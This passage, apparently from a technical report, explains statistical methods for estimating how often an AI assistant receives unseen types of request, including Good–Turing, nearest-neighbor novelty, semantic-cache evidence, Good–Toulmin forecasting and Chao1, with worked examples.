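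At a threshold of five, the correction is small. The hospital figure of 94.9% corresponds to 261 of 275 admissions. The other 14 belong to diagnosis codes with at least five admissions each, so there are at most two such codes, and at most one has exactly five. The corrected estimate is 96.7% if one does and 94.9% if neither does.

The small samples are a more serious problem. Five admissions out of 275 is 1.8%, so a diagnosis that makes up 1% of all admissions would probably count as a blind spot here. In a database of 100,000 admissions, the same diagnosis would have about 1,000 examples. The 95% figure, which comes from a sample of 275, is therefore weak evidence about hospital data in general.

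The matching figure for wearable sensors, also 94.9%, comes from 1,674 short stretches of movement that Pal and colleagues divided very finely by orientation and intensity for this comparison. Under the plain activity labels, the five activities with listed counts have between 122 and 307 examples each, far above the threshold. The two figures would not have matched under a coarser division, and nothing in the data determines how fine the division should be. Pal and colleagues nonetheless take the match as evidence that large blind spots are a general property of deployed systems. The 1,533 observations in their public sensor dataset are also far from independent, because they come from only two people and each five-second window overlaps the next by half.

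The figure for the example log is lower at the same threshold. If the log's counts continue to follow the power law from the previous section, f4 is 84 and f5 is 57, and types seen fewer than five times account for about 31% of future requests.

Pal and colleagues also connect blind-spot mass to accuracy. If B is the blind-spot mass, then

overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-supported types + B × accuracy on the rest.

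Suppose a model answers 95% of requests correctly when their type has at least three examples in the log, and 60% otherwise. If the blind-spot mass B is 25.2%, its overall accuracy is 86.2%. Pal and colleagues describe this as a ceiling that limited data places on performance. But the equation holds for any division of requests into two groups, and B limits performance only if accuracy on the rare types is low, which has to be established by testing. If the model is right 95% of the time on both groups, a blind-spot mass of 25% does not lower its overall accuracy.

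There is sometimes good reason to expect low accuracy. Kalai and colleagues consider facts that follow no learnable pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing a thousand doesn't help predict the next. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Requests usually have more structure, so a model that has helped plan funerals for a cat and a hamster has most of what it needs to help plan one for a parrot.

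Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each type by the harm that a failure would cause. Their illustration sets a threshold of 150 examples and compares two states of the wearer, walking and falling forward. Walking has 307 examples, so it contributes nothing. Falling forward has 122, or 7.3% of the data, and contributes the full 7.3% because it has the highest weight. A developer could weight request types in the same way, but only those already in the log, because nobody can assign a harm to an unseen type.

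### False singletons

Labeling errors can distort the estimate because it depends entirely on singletons. A false singleton is a request that belongs with others in the log but has been given its own type. If a classifier makes this mistake with 2% of requests, it creates about 180 false singletons in the example log, including a few requests left alone because the only other request of their type was mislabeled. The estimated unseen mass then rises from 15% to 16.8%.

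The same error rate distorts the estimate far more when traffic is more repetitive. For a train company's refund assistant with a true unseen mass of 0.1%, the estimate would be about 2.1%, some twenty times too high. A larger log would not help, because the number of false singletons grows in proportion to the number of requests. The estimate would level off near 2%, and the assistant would appear to keep receiving new types of request indefinitely.

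Calculating f1/n for random subsamples of increasing size can reveal this. Under a fixed distribution, the expected unseen mass keeps falling toward zero as the sample grows, so an estimate that levels off well above zero is a reason to suspect the labels. A very heavy tail can also look flat over a limited range, so a flat estimate does not prove the labels are wrong. The earlier check, in which people search for matches to 200 randomly chosen singletons, is more direct.

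Some singletons are real but irrelevant, such as a pocket-dialed string of letters or half a sentence that someone sent by accident. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery with AI, addresses the same problem with invalid machine-generated candidates. In both cases, the share of singletons estimates the chance of anything new, valid or not, so it is only an upper bound on the chance of something new and valid. If 200 of the example log's 1,500 singletons are junk, the chance that the next request is both new and meaningful is about 13%.

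Genuine singletons can also be missing, for example because a privacy filter removed small groups. No formula can then recover the unseen mass from the remaining counts.

### New types within one part of the traffic

Setting the junk aside is one use of a more general method, which Feldman and colleagues call the restricted Good–Turing estimator. The analyst defines a region, which can be any set of possible requests, and divides the number of singletons inside it by n, the size of the whole log. The result estimates the chance that the next request falls in the region and is of an unseen type. If 90 of the 1,500 singletons concern medicines, the estimated chance of a new type of medicine request is about 0.9%. The interval from f1 and f2 still applies, with both counts restricted to the region. If 20 types of medicine request occur twice, the interval is about 0.2 percentage points either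 way.

Estimating the chance of an unseen type within one region of requests is more useful to a developer than estimating the total chance, because novelty matters more in some regions than in others. But the estimate is easy to misuse, because the analyst has to define the region without looking at the log.

Suppose someone lists every type that occurs once in the example log and uses that list as the region. The region contains all 1,500 singletons, so the estimate is 15%. But every type on the list is already in the log, so the true chance that the next request is both unseen and on the list is zero. Feldman and colleagues use a region like this to prove that the method can fail, and in their construction the estimate is about 37% when the correct answer is zero. A developer could make a milder version of the mistake by reading the log for surprising requests and then defining "surprising"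 to fit them.

Feldman and colleagues prove that an analyst can pick one region from a list of L candidates drawn up in advance and still have a mean squared error of at most order (ln L + 1)/n. This bound grows slowly with L, so choosing among ten definitions written in advance is fine with 10,000 requests. If the analyst has to read real requests to write the definition, they can write it using one half of the log and count singletons in the other half.

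### When the unseen mass is very small

An estimate that may be off by one percentage point is tolerable when the unseen mass is 15% but useless when it is 0.01%. A developer who worries about rare disasters needs relative accuracy, such as an estimate within 10% of the true value, however small that value is. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can reliably achieve this for every distribution, no matter how large the log.

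The proof starts with a distribution in which each type is half as likely as the one before. It then splits every type after the first into a pair, giving a quarter of the type's probability to one member and three quarters to the other. A log might contain every type down to a certain pair, only one member of that pair, and nothing rarer. If the pair holds 1% of the probability, everything rarer holds another 1%, so the unseen mass is 1.25% if the missing member is the small one and 1.75% if it is the large one. Even if we know the traffic has this general shape, the same log could come from either case, so any single estimate will be wrong by at least a sixth in one of them.

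The proof shows that the chance of failure is at least about one in 10,000. Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the largest bound they could prove, but this one does not shrink as the log grows. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018) prove the same impossibility more simply in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*.

Relative accuracy is hard to achieve when the tail is light. Good–Turing achieves it when the expected number of singletons grows without limit as the log grows, but in the halving distribution that number stays at about 1.4. A log of 1,000 requests from that distribution will usually have between zero and three singletons, so the estimate can range from 0% to 0.3% when the expected unseen mass is 0.14%. With a power-law tail, the number of singletons keeps growing. A random half of the example log would have about 990 singletons, compared with 1,500 in the full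 log, and the error of 0.9 points is only 6% of the estimate. Unseen mass is therefore easiest to measure in relative terms for the traffic that developers describe as having a long tail.

A log can still set an upper limit on a very small probability. By the Poisson interval, it would take about 3.7 million independent requests with no singletons to support the claim that unseen types account for less than one request in a million. If one of those requests were mislabeled as a singleton, the limit would rise to about 1.5 in a million.

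## Measuring novelty by distance, without clusters

An analyst can estimate how often new requests are unlike earlier ones without sorting requests into types. They choose a distance r and count a request as novel if no earlier request's embedding lies within r of its own. This avoids choosing a number of clusters or deciding what to do with noise, but the choice of r affects the result as much as granularity does in clustering.

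### Counting requests with no close neighbor

The estimate uses the distance from each request to its nearest neighbor, the most similar other request in the log. Here are five requests with invented distances.

| Request | Distance to nearest neighbor |
| --- | --- |
| My train was cancelled, can I get a refund? | 0.4 |
| Train never came, I want my money back | 0.4 |
| Write a poem for my sister's birthday | 0.7 |
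| Write a toast for my brother's wedding | 0.7 |
| What is this coin with a hole in it? | 1.2 |

With r = 0.5, three of the five requests have no neighbor within r, so the estimated chance that the next request is novel is 60%. With r = 0.8, only the request about the coin has no neighbor within r, and the estimate is 20%. The same list of distances gives the estimate for every r.

The Good–Turing estimate is a special case. If requests of the same type are at distance 0 and all others are at distance 1, then for any r below 1 the requests without a neighbor are exactly the singletons.

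Sorting requests into types requires that if A matches B and B matches C, then A also matches C. Closeness doesn't guarantee this. In *From Exact Hits to Close Enough*, Biton and Friedman (2026) found cases where one request was close to two others that were not close to each other. A clustering algorithm has to merge all three or separate a close pair. The nearest-neighbor method avoids this choice because it only compares pairs. However, it produces no types, so it can estimate how often novel requests arrive but not how many kinds of request there are.

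### The error bound

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026) prove in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most 7/n, where n is the number of requests. For 10,000 requests, the typical (root-mean-square) error is therefore at most about 2.6 percentage points. The bound holds for any distribution, however heavy its tail, and in any number of dimensions. It requires that r be fixed and that the requests be drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

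The estimate is stable because removing one request affects only the texts that are within r of that request and no other. The regions for different requests can't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 and average at most 1/n. Removing a request therefore barely changes what counts as novel, and a log missing one request is a good substitute for the full log.

The result appeared earlier in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022). One example there is the probability that lightning will strike more than a given distance from every recorded strike. Maurer credits the main step of the proof to Chatterjee. His version requires only a continuous measure of dissimilarity that is symmetric and zero for identical items, not a true distance. It therefore covers cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point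 in the same direction).

A 95% guarantee is weaker than the typical error suggests. By Maurer's bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

1/n + √(3/(nδ))

of the true value. For 10,000 requests and δ = 0.05, this is 7.8 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the corresponding guarantee about types. Narrowing it to one point would take about 600,000 requests. The interval is wide because nobody has proved that large errors become exponentially rare, as they do for types. Maurer thinks this may not be true in general.

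Maurer's second method works better for an analyst who needs only an upper limit. It goes through the log in a fixed order and counts how many of the last m requests had no earlier neighbor within r. With 95% confidence, the chance that the next request is novel is at most that share plus √(2 ln 20/m), which is 3.5 percentage points for m = 5,000. This tends to overestimate novelty, because earlier requests had fewer predecessors to match. The method is most useful when novelty is very low. If none of the last 5,000 requests in a log of 10,000 was novel on arrival, another of Maurer's bounds limits the chance to 0.17%.

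#### One vague request can cover the whole log

The estimate can be accurate even when the definition of novelty gives a silly result. In a set of 500 requests where every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.88, all 500 are novel at a cutoff of 0.9. If someone then sends the vague request "Can you help me with this?", which has a similarity of 0.94 to each of them, none of the 500 is novel anymore, because each now has that request as a neighbor.

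Maurer uses a similar construction to prove that no method can reliably estimate, for every distribution, the average novelty across all possible logs of a given size. Whether a log contains the central point can change its novelty from nearly 100% to zero. The estimate therefore applies to the log in hand, and a second log from the same traffic could have a very different novelty. To guard against this, the analyst should list and read the requests that are the nearest neighbors of unusually many others.

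### Other definitions of a neighbor

A single distance r treats all subjects alike, but a developer might want a smaller r for questions about medicines than for poems. The October 2026 framework by Feldman and colleagues allows this. They prove that the mean squared error is still of order 1/n for any rule that determines which texts are neighbors of a request, as long as the analyst fixes the rule in advance. The rule can work in only one direction, so a request for a birthday cake without eggs or gluten might cover a later request for an ordinary birthday cake, but not the reverse.

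Their general formula bounds the mean squared error by 1/(2n) plus three times the average probability of the region that changes when one request is removed. For novelty, that average probability is at most 1/n, so the bound is 3.5/n, half of Chatterjee and colleagues' bound. With 10,000 requests, the typical error is at most 1.9 percentage points.

The same formula covers requests with few neighbors, which may matter to a developer who needs more than one similar example. The estimate is the share of requests with fewer than k neighbors within distance r, and its mean squared error is at most (3k + 0.5)/n. With k = 5 and n = 10,000 requests, the typical error is at most 3.9 percentage points.

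Feldman et al. and Yi also study the chance that the next request is a neighbor of some text that occurs exactly k times in the log. Feldman et al.'s bound on the typical error includes a term that grows with the logarithm of n, and they asked whether that term was necessary. In November 2026, Yi proved that it isn't. For 10,000 requests and texts that occur once, Yi's result lowers the bound from 8.4 points to 4.9.

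This quantity differs from novelty, but a developer could use it to estimate how much future traffic will resemble a prompt that only one person has sent. A request near a one-off prompt may also be near a hundred common ones, so a high value doesn't mean that the log has few relevant examples. Counting neighbors is a more direct way to check that. *Data-Dependent Probability Estimation via Sample Amplification* (2026) extends the theory to less stable quantities, but its guarantee depends on the number of possible observations, which is unknown for requests.

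### Choosing and calibrating the distance

An analyst who chooses r after seeing the nearest-neighbor distances can get almost any level of novelty. Novelty is 100% if r is just below the smallest distance in the log and zero if r equals the largest. The following procedure avoids this.

1. Fix the embedding model, the unit of a request, and a list of candidate distances.
2. Set aside some requests for calibration. Have people judge pairs of them at each candidate distance, using the criterion from the section on grouping: should the same rule or behavior settle both requests?
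3. Choose r by a standard written in advance, such as the largest distance at which at least 60% of judged pairs pass.
4. In the remaining requests, find each request's nearest neighbor among those sent by other users.
5. Publish the share without a neighbor at every candidate distance, along with the judges' results.

The invented figures below illustrate possible results for the example log. For embeddings scaled to length one, distance is √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine similarity.

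| Cosine similarity | Distance r | Judged pairs that pass | Requests with no neighbor within r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 94% | 62% |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 83% | 41% |
| 0.85 | 0.55 | 61% | 24% |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 38% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 20% | 6% |

The 60% standard gives a similarity of 0.85 and a novelty estimate of 24%. A 65% standard would have given an estimate of 41%, and a 35% standard would have given 13%. A reader who saw only "24%, with a typical error of 2.6 points" would be far too confident in it.

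The error bound applies to each row separately. The expected value of the largest squared error among five rows is at most five times the bound for one row, so the typical largest error is at most 5.9 points. David Aldous has conjectured that a single bound of order 1/n covers every possible r at once, but nobody has proved it.

#### Cutoffs from published work

Copying a cutoff from another study is risky because the right value depends on the data and the embedding model. Biton and Friedman used similarity cutoffs of about 0.88 for near-duplicates, 0.75 for texts with the same meaning, and 0.60 for texts on the same broad topic. They chose these values from established benchmarks but note that suitable cutoffs depend on the data.

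*Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity in three public collections of text pairs, labeled by whether the two texts meant the same thing. The median similarity of pairs with the same meaning was 0.86 for Quora questions, 0.83 for a general collection of paraphrases, and 0.76 for medical questions. For pairs with different meanings, the median averaged 0.62.

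Half of the duplicates fall below the median, so with a cutoff of 0.86 the method would miss half of the duplicate Quora questions and more than half of the medical ones. A developer who applied this cutoff to both a general assistant and a medical one might conclude that the medical assistant received more novel requests, when its users had only worded the same questions in more varied ways.

Chatterjee and colleagues warn against fixed cutoffs for a related reason. They want to know whether a new item, such as a DNA sequence or a melody, is suspiciously close to something in a database. A rule such as "99% similar" doesn't account for how densely packed the database is, so they compare the new item's nearest-neighbor distance with the distances inside the database. In each of 500 trials, they drew 40 of 200 bacterial DNA sequences at random and compared them with the other 160. The closest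 1% of distances were below 0.155 within the samples and below 0.146 between the samples and the other sequences, so the distances within a sample were a good guide to its distances from sequences outside it.

An analyst could use the same comparison to flag individual requests that are unusually far from all the others, but not to measure how much novelty a log contains. If a request counts as novel when it is farther from its nearest neighbor than 95% of requests in the log are from theirs, about 5% of requests will be novel in any log.

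#### Users and log size

Excluding neighbors from the same user prevents a person's own follow-ups from making their requests look familiar. It doesn't make the requests independent, so an error bound based on 10,000 requests is too small if only 500 people sent them. The analyst can instead calculate the share of each user's requests that have no neighbor from anyone else, and average these shares over users. Feldman and colleagues' formula then applies with the number of users in place of the number of requests. For 500 independently sampled users, the typical error is at most 8.4 points, no matter how many requests each user sent.

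Maurer proves that novelty, like the unseen mass, falls toward zero as a log grows, for any fixed r above zero. An analyst comparing two products should therefore draw samples of equal size from their logs. Comparing 10,000 requests with each other takes about 50 million distance calculations, which is easy for a computer. For many millions of requests, analysts usually rely on approximate search, which sometimes misses the true nearest neighbor and so makes novelty look higher than it is.

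### Repeated prompts in Chatbot Arena

The simplest version of the method counts only exact or nearly exact copies as neighbors. Chatbot Arena provides some evidence of how common such copies are. Its staff removed duplicates from the published datasets, so researchers examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates eliminated an average of 20.14% of prompts, with a peak of 26.5% in March. Of the December prompts, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and 9% had a January match with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

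The share of prompts that remain after deduplication overstates novelty, because deduplication keeps one copy of every repeated prompt. Suppose a month has 1,000 prompts and deduplication removes 200. If every repeated prompt occurred exactly twice, 400 prompts had a copy elsewhere in the month, and the leave-one-out estimate of novelty is 60%. If one prompt accounts for all the repetition, 201 prompts had a copy, and the estimate is about 80%. Other patterns of repetition can give estimates between these two values.

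Novelty in January is the share of January's prompts that were absent in December. The comparison between months instead measures the share of December's prompts that came back in January. If one of December's prompts was a popular riddle that hundreds of people pasted in January, the share of January's prompts that had also appeared in December could be far above 7.3%.

Lowering the standard from identical text to a similarity of 0.95 added only 1.7 percentage points. A cutoff of 0.95 probably misses most rewordings, so the small increase may not mean that people rarely ask the same thing in different words. Kim and colleagues' duplicates typically had similarities of about 0.82, although they used a different embedding model, so the scales may not match. The other 91% of December's prompts had no near-copy among the January prompts that reached Cohere, but many may still have had a close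 equivalent in meaning.

Other features of the data could raise or lower the measured repetition. People comparing models may reuse a favorite test question more often than they would repeat an ordinary request. The figures also combine one person's repeats with copies sent by different people. Chatbot Arena sends each prompt to two models, so a contest between two Cohere models could have entered the same prompt twice, but copies that went only to other companies' models are missing. The figures are good evidence that some prompts recur nearly word for word, which matters to anyone who tests models on them, but weak evidence of how often people bring new situations to a model.

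### Testing nearness with semantic caches

A semantic cache reuses a stored answer when a new request is close enough to an old one, so tests of these caches can show whether nearby requests can share an answer. A hit means the cache found a stored request within the cutoff, and a false hit is one where the stored answer was wrong for the new request.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) gives hit and error rates for two benchmark sets, one named for LMArena (the organization behind Chatbot Arena) and one consisting of search queries.

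| Cosine similarity cutoff | LMArena set: hits | LMArena set: errors | Search queries: hits | Search queries: errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.16% | 28.1% | 4.66% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.68% | 10.9% | 1.37% |

At a cutoff of 0.80, at least a third of the reused answers to search queries were wrong. The paper attributes the higher error rate to short, keyword-heavy queries, which produce more easily confused pairs. Even at 0.99, some errors remained in both sets. The hit rates come from benchmarks, so they don't show how often requests repeat in ordinary traffic.

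The share of queries without a hit is roughly the share that the distance method would have counted as novel when they arrived. For the search queries, it rises from 14% at a similarity cutoff of 0.80 to 89% at 0.99. No cutoff in between is obviously correct, because lowering it matches more questions that are actually different, while raising it counts more rewordings as new.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why adjusting the cutoff can't remove both errors. Adding a condition to a request can change the correct answer while hardly moving the embedding. If a request that needs a different answer is closer to the stored request than a rewording is, every cutoff that accepts the rewording also accepts the wrong match. Such pairs are common in practice, because the similarity scores of correct and incorrect hits overlap.

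Hits are also easier to check than misses. A person can check a hit by comparing two requests, but *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) notes that checking whether the cache held a suitable answer for a miss could require comparing the request with every stored entry. The paper therefore recommends plotting the accuracy of hits against the hit rate at different cutoffs. That plot would help an analyst estimate how many "familiar" requests are really new, but not how many "novel" ones have a match that the embedding model placed too far away.

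Kim and colleagues' cache, which runs in a working product, loosens its cutoff when the servers are busy, so its hit rate can rise without any change in what people ask. The system also can't handle requests that depend on earlier turns, and it performs relatively poorly on coding and debugging. An r that works for general questions may therefore work poorly on a coding agent's log.

Caching also requires a different standard of similarity than rules and training do. A cache must distinguish "Summarize the plot of Star Wars" from "Summarize the plot of Star Trek" because they need different answers, but to a developer writing rules for a model's behavior, they are the same kind of request. A cache's error rate can therefore overstate how often the distance method wrongly treats a request as familiar for the developer's purpose.

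Other false hits matter for both purposes. For example, "How do I get into my email account if I don't have the password?" and "How do I get into my wife's email account if I don't have the password?" are almost identical in wording and would probably be close in embedding space. The first is a routine login request, but the second may come from someone who wants to read another person's messages without permission, or from someone whose wife is in a coma, so a model should find out more before it helps. If the log contains only the first question, the distance method will probably count the second as familiar and leave it off the list of novel requests for the developer to read.

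## Projecting how many new types appear as traffic grows

The unseen mass describes only the next request. A developer deciding whether to keep collecting examples may want to know how many new types the next 10,000 or 100,000 requests will bring. Forecasts from a log can be good for about as many further requests as the log already contains. Beyond that, they depend more and more on assumptions about types that are not in the log.

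### Drawing an accumulation curve

An accumulation curve drawn from one ordering of the log is jagged, and a different ordering gives a different curve. Analysts therefore shuffle the log many times and average the curves. The average also has an exact formula. In a random subsample of m requests from a log of n, a type with a count of x is absent with probability

C(n − x, m) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding these probabilities over all types gives the expected number of absent types.

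If 10 of the 20 requests in the first section's log are chosen at random, the coin, the parking fine and the parrot each have a 50% chance of being absent. The chance is 24% for the translated menu, 11% for summaries, 1.6% for emails and 0.2% for Python bugs. These seven chances add up to 1.9, which is the average number of types missing, so ten requests contain about 5.1 of the seven types on average.

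The slope of the averaged curve is the novelty rate. The curve's final step rises by f1/n, the Good–Turing estimate, because the last request in a shuffled log adds a new type only if no other request in the log has the same type. For the example log, the curve passes through about 1,650 types at 5,000 requests, where the slope is about 20%, and reaches 2,500 types at 10,000 requests, where the slope is 15%. Reporting the slope is safer than calling the curve "flattening", because almost any curve looks flat on a wide enough chart.

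### The Good–Toulmin series

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published an improved version of Fisher's answer in 1956. *Estimating the number of unseen species* describes their method, which alternately adds and subtracts the counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on) to give an estimate of 75 new species.

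For a further t × n requests, the predicted number of new types is

f1·t − f2·t² + f3·t³ − f4·t⁴ + …

To see why, take a type with an expected count of λ in the log, and suppose its count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. The type is absent from the log with probability e^(−λ) and appears in the later requests with probability 1 − e^(−tλ), which expands to tλ − (tλ)²/2 + (tλ)³/6 and so on. Multiplying the two probabilities gives t times the chance of a count of one, minus t² times the chance of a count of two, plus t³ times the chance of a count of three, and so on. Adding these up over all types gives the series, with the observed f1, f2 and f3 in place of their expected values, so the analyst doesn't need to know λ or how many types exist.

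For 1,000 further requests, t is 0.1, and the estimate for the example log is 150 − 3 + 0.1, or about 147 new types. For another 10,000 requests, t is 1. If the higher counts continue the power law from the section on concentration, the series sums to about 1,290 new types.

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) gives the first proven prediction interval for the series. The variance is the prediction plus the sum of t^(2x) over all the types seen, where x is a type's count. At 95% confidence, this gives 147 ± 25 new types in the next 1,000 requests and 1,290 ± 120 in the next 10,000. Eriksson also proves that, for t up to 1, no other method can reduce the worst-case mean squared error by more than half. These results assume that requests are independent and come from a fixed distribution.

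### Forecasting beyond a doubling

When t is greater than 1, the powers of t that multiply the counts grow with each term, and the series becomes unusable. At t = 2, a single type with exactly 50 requests would subtract about a quadrillion types from the forecast. Cutting the series off after a few terms doesn't help, because the last term kept can dominate the total.

Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted found a better solution in 1976 while estimating how many words Shakespeare knew. Their method shrinks the later terms gradually, which has the same effect as cutting the series at a random point and averaging the results. The weight on the i-th term is the probability of getting at least i heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + t). For a log of 10,000 requests and t = 2, the rule in *Estimating the number of unseen species* gives k = 8.

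| Times seen in the example log | Types | Term in the plain series | Weight | Weighted term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,500 | +3,000 | 96% | +2,883 |
| 2 | 300 | −1,200 | 80% | −966 |
| 3 | 140 | +1,120 | 53% | +596 |
| 4 | 84 | −1,344 | 26% | −348 |
| 5 | 57 | +1,824 | 9% | +160 |
| 6 | 42 | −2,688 | 2% | −53 |
| 7 | 32 | +4,096 | 0.3% | +11 |
| 8 | 26 | −6,656 | 0.02% | −1 |

The weighted terms add up to about 2,280 new types in the next 20,000 requests. If the rare types follow the power law, the true expected number is about 2,330, so the estimate is only about 2% too low here.

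Smoothing introduces bias, which standard intervals don't account for. Eriksson simulated samples of about 1,000 words with the word frequencies of *Hamlet* and used a newer version of the smoothing to forecast how many new distinct words would appear in the next 2,000 or 5,000. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true number 86% of the time for the shorter forecast and 15% for the longer one. Intervals from Eriksson's own estimator, which is chosen by numerical optimization to minimize a bound on the worst-case error, contained it about 95% of the time for both.

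#### How far any method can predict

Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu prove in *Estimating the number of unseen species* that smoothing works when t, the ratio of future requests to the n already logged, is at most a constant multiple of ln n, and that no method can go further for every distribution. Since ln n is 9.2 for 10,000 requests and 13.8 for a million, logging 100 times as many requests raises the limit on t by only about 50%.

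Their proof uses the related problem of counting all the types that exist. If no type is rarer than some known limit, a long enough run of further requests would reveal nearly every type, so a method that could predict that far ahead could also count them all. Earlier work had proved that such a count is impossible when the sample is too small. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) cite the result that counting S types reliably takes at least about S/ln S samples. By that rule of thumb, 10,000 requests would be too few to count a population of more than about 117,000 types.

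The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the error is measured as a share of the further requests. For 20,000 further requests, an error of 5% is 1,000 types, almost half of the 2,280 forecast.

An analyst can forecast much further by assuming a power law. Eriksson's formula gives the number of new types as S × ((1 + t)^(f1/S) − 1), where S is the number of types already seen. With f1/S = 0.6, the example log would gain about 7,450 types by the time it reached 100,000 requests. From the first 5% of *Hamlet*, the formula came within 5% of the number of distinct words in the whole play, while the smoothed series missed by 44%. The formula did much worse on simulated packs of trading cards, because a card set is finite and the formula has no upper limit on the number of types. After five of 48 packs, it missed the final number of different cards by an average of 105%, compared with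 29% for the smoothed series.

### Chao1, a lower bound on the number of types

If the total number of types is limited, an analyst may want to estimate it. The most common estimator, Chao1, adds f1²/(2·f2) to the number of types seen. For the example log, this gives 2,500 + 1,500²/600 = 6,250. A corrected version, which also works when f2 is zero, adds f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)) instead and gives 6,235.

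Chao1 is a lower bound because, under the Poisson model, the square of the expected f1 is at most twice the expected f2 times the expected number of unseen types. They are equal only if all the types that might be missing are equally rare. If some are rarer than others, more than 3,750 types are missing. There is no upper bound, because you can't use a log to rule out a million types that together account for one request in a billion.

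Careful researchers treat the Chao1 estimate as a minimum. *A majority of HIV persistence during antiretroviral therapy*, which studies how many distinct viral sequences patients carry, uses Chao1 for the lower limit and a separate model for the upper limit. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* warns against using Chao1 to rank two communities by their total number of types, since the one with the higher minimum may have the lower total. The same problem applies to comparing two products' request logs.

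Chao1 estimates are meaningless when singletons have been removed from the data. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, criticize a widespread practice in microbiology. Researchers identify microbes by their DNA, and common software deletes sequences that appear only once because it can't distinguish them from reading errors. Many researchers then calculate Chao1 from what remains. Because f1 is zero, the resulting estimate is just the number of types the software kept.

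Some researchers also draw a random subsample to make their samples equal in size. This produces new singletons, but they give no information about the deleted ones. Deng and colleagues don't think keeping every singleton solves the problem either, because many are errors. They suggest using coarser groups, which errors affect less, or measures that depend less on singletons, such as entropy. A request log published with a minimum group size is also missing its singletons, and an outsider can't recover them by subsampling.

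### Different populations behind the same counts

f1 and f2 are of little use for predicting the distant future, as two invented populations illustrate. In expectation, both produce the example log's 2,500 types, including 1,500 singletons and 300 types seen twice.

One population is open, so it never runs out of rare types, and the number of types found grows as the number of requests to the power 0.6. The other is closed and has 6,250 types, of which 656 are common and 5,594 are rare. Each rare type has a probability of one in 25,000 and an expected count of 0.4 in the log, so the expected number of singletons among the rare types is 5,594 × 0.4 × e^(−0.4) ≈ 1,500.

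The open-population and closed-population models predict nearly the same number of new types in the next 10,000 requests, 1,290 and 1,240, a difference well within the interval of ±120. By 100,000 requests, the unseen mass is 6.0% in the open population and 0.4% in the closed one. A company that planned to handle unfamiliar requests by hand would have 15 times as much work if the population were open.

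The open population produces the example log's 140 types seen three times, while the closed one produces only about 40. But a closed population can also match the log if its rare types differ in frequency. For example, a population with about 7,930 types with an expected count of 0.22 in the log, 595 with an expected count of 2.6, and 405 common ones matches f1, f2, f3 and f4.

| | Open | Closed, equally rare types | Closed, mixed frequencies |
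| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Types in existence | unlimited | 6,250 | about 8,930 |
| Types seen three times in the log | 140 | 40 | 140 |
| New types in the next 10,000 requests | 1,290 | 1,240 | 1,290 |
| Unseen mass at 20,000 requests | 11.4% | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| Types found by 100,000 requests | 9,950 | 6,150 | 8,020 |
| Unseen mass at 100,000 requests | 6.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Adding more levels of rarity would match even more counts. So a log of 10,000 requests can't prove that the supply of new types is unlimited, however well a power law fits it.

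In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many theorems language models could name, including ones that hadn't yet come up. They collected 600,000 answers from 30,000 prompts that each asked for 20 theorems, then used Efron and Thisted's weights to predict what 100 times as many answers would add. That is far beyond the proven limit, since ln 600,000 is only about 13. ChatGPT-4o had named 702 different theorems, and they estimated a total of 1,189.

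They chose k from 6, 8 and 10 by cross-validation, which can only check horizons that the data cover. The choice matters a great deal at t = 100, where k = 6 predicts about 6,150 new types for the example log and k = 10 predicts about 8,750. The correct number would be about 37,400 in the open population and about 3,750 in the closed one with equally rare types.

### Back-tests in software fuzzing

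Programmers have tested estimators of this kind in fuzzing, the practice of running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. To learn how much of the program's code the inputs could ever reach, they treat each piece of code as a species and estimate how many remain unseen.

The total amount of reachable code in a large program is usually unknown, so in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose testing 12 estimators on 100 generated programs in which they know which code is reachable. They would fuzz each program, about 100,000 lines long, 100 times for at least 24 hours, then check how often the estimators' 90% intervals contain the true total. The paper is a plan and has no results yet.

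Liyanage and colleagues also plan a check that works without knowing the true total. Researchers usually divide a fuzzing run into intervals, such as 15 minutes, and record which pieces of code the program reached in each. A reliable estimate of the total shouldn't change much if they switch to 60-minute intervals. The idea comes from a 2024 study by Kuznetsov and colleagues, who estimated how many deliberately planted faults a set of tests could detect. Their estimates proved unreliable when the sampling unit changed. An analyst can run the same check on a request log by recording which types occur each day, then each week, and comparing the estimated totals.

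A 2023 fuzzing study found the counts more reliable for deciding when to stop testing than for estimating the total early on. Testers could stop when f2 reached f1. In the closed population with equally rare types, f2 would reach f1 at about 50,000 requests, when the unseen mass is 3%. In the open population it would never do so, because f2 stays at a fifth of f1 however large the log becomes. The ratio of f2 to f1 is therefore worth tracking as a log grows, although a ratio that hasn't risen yet may still rise later.

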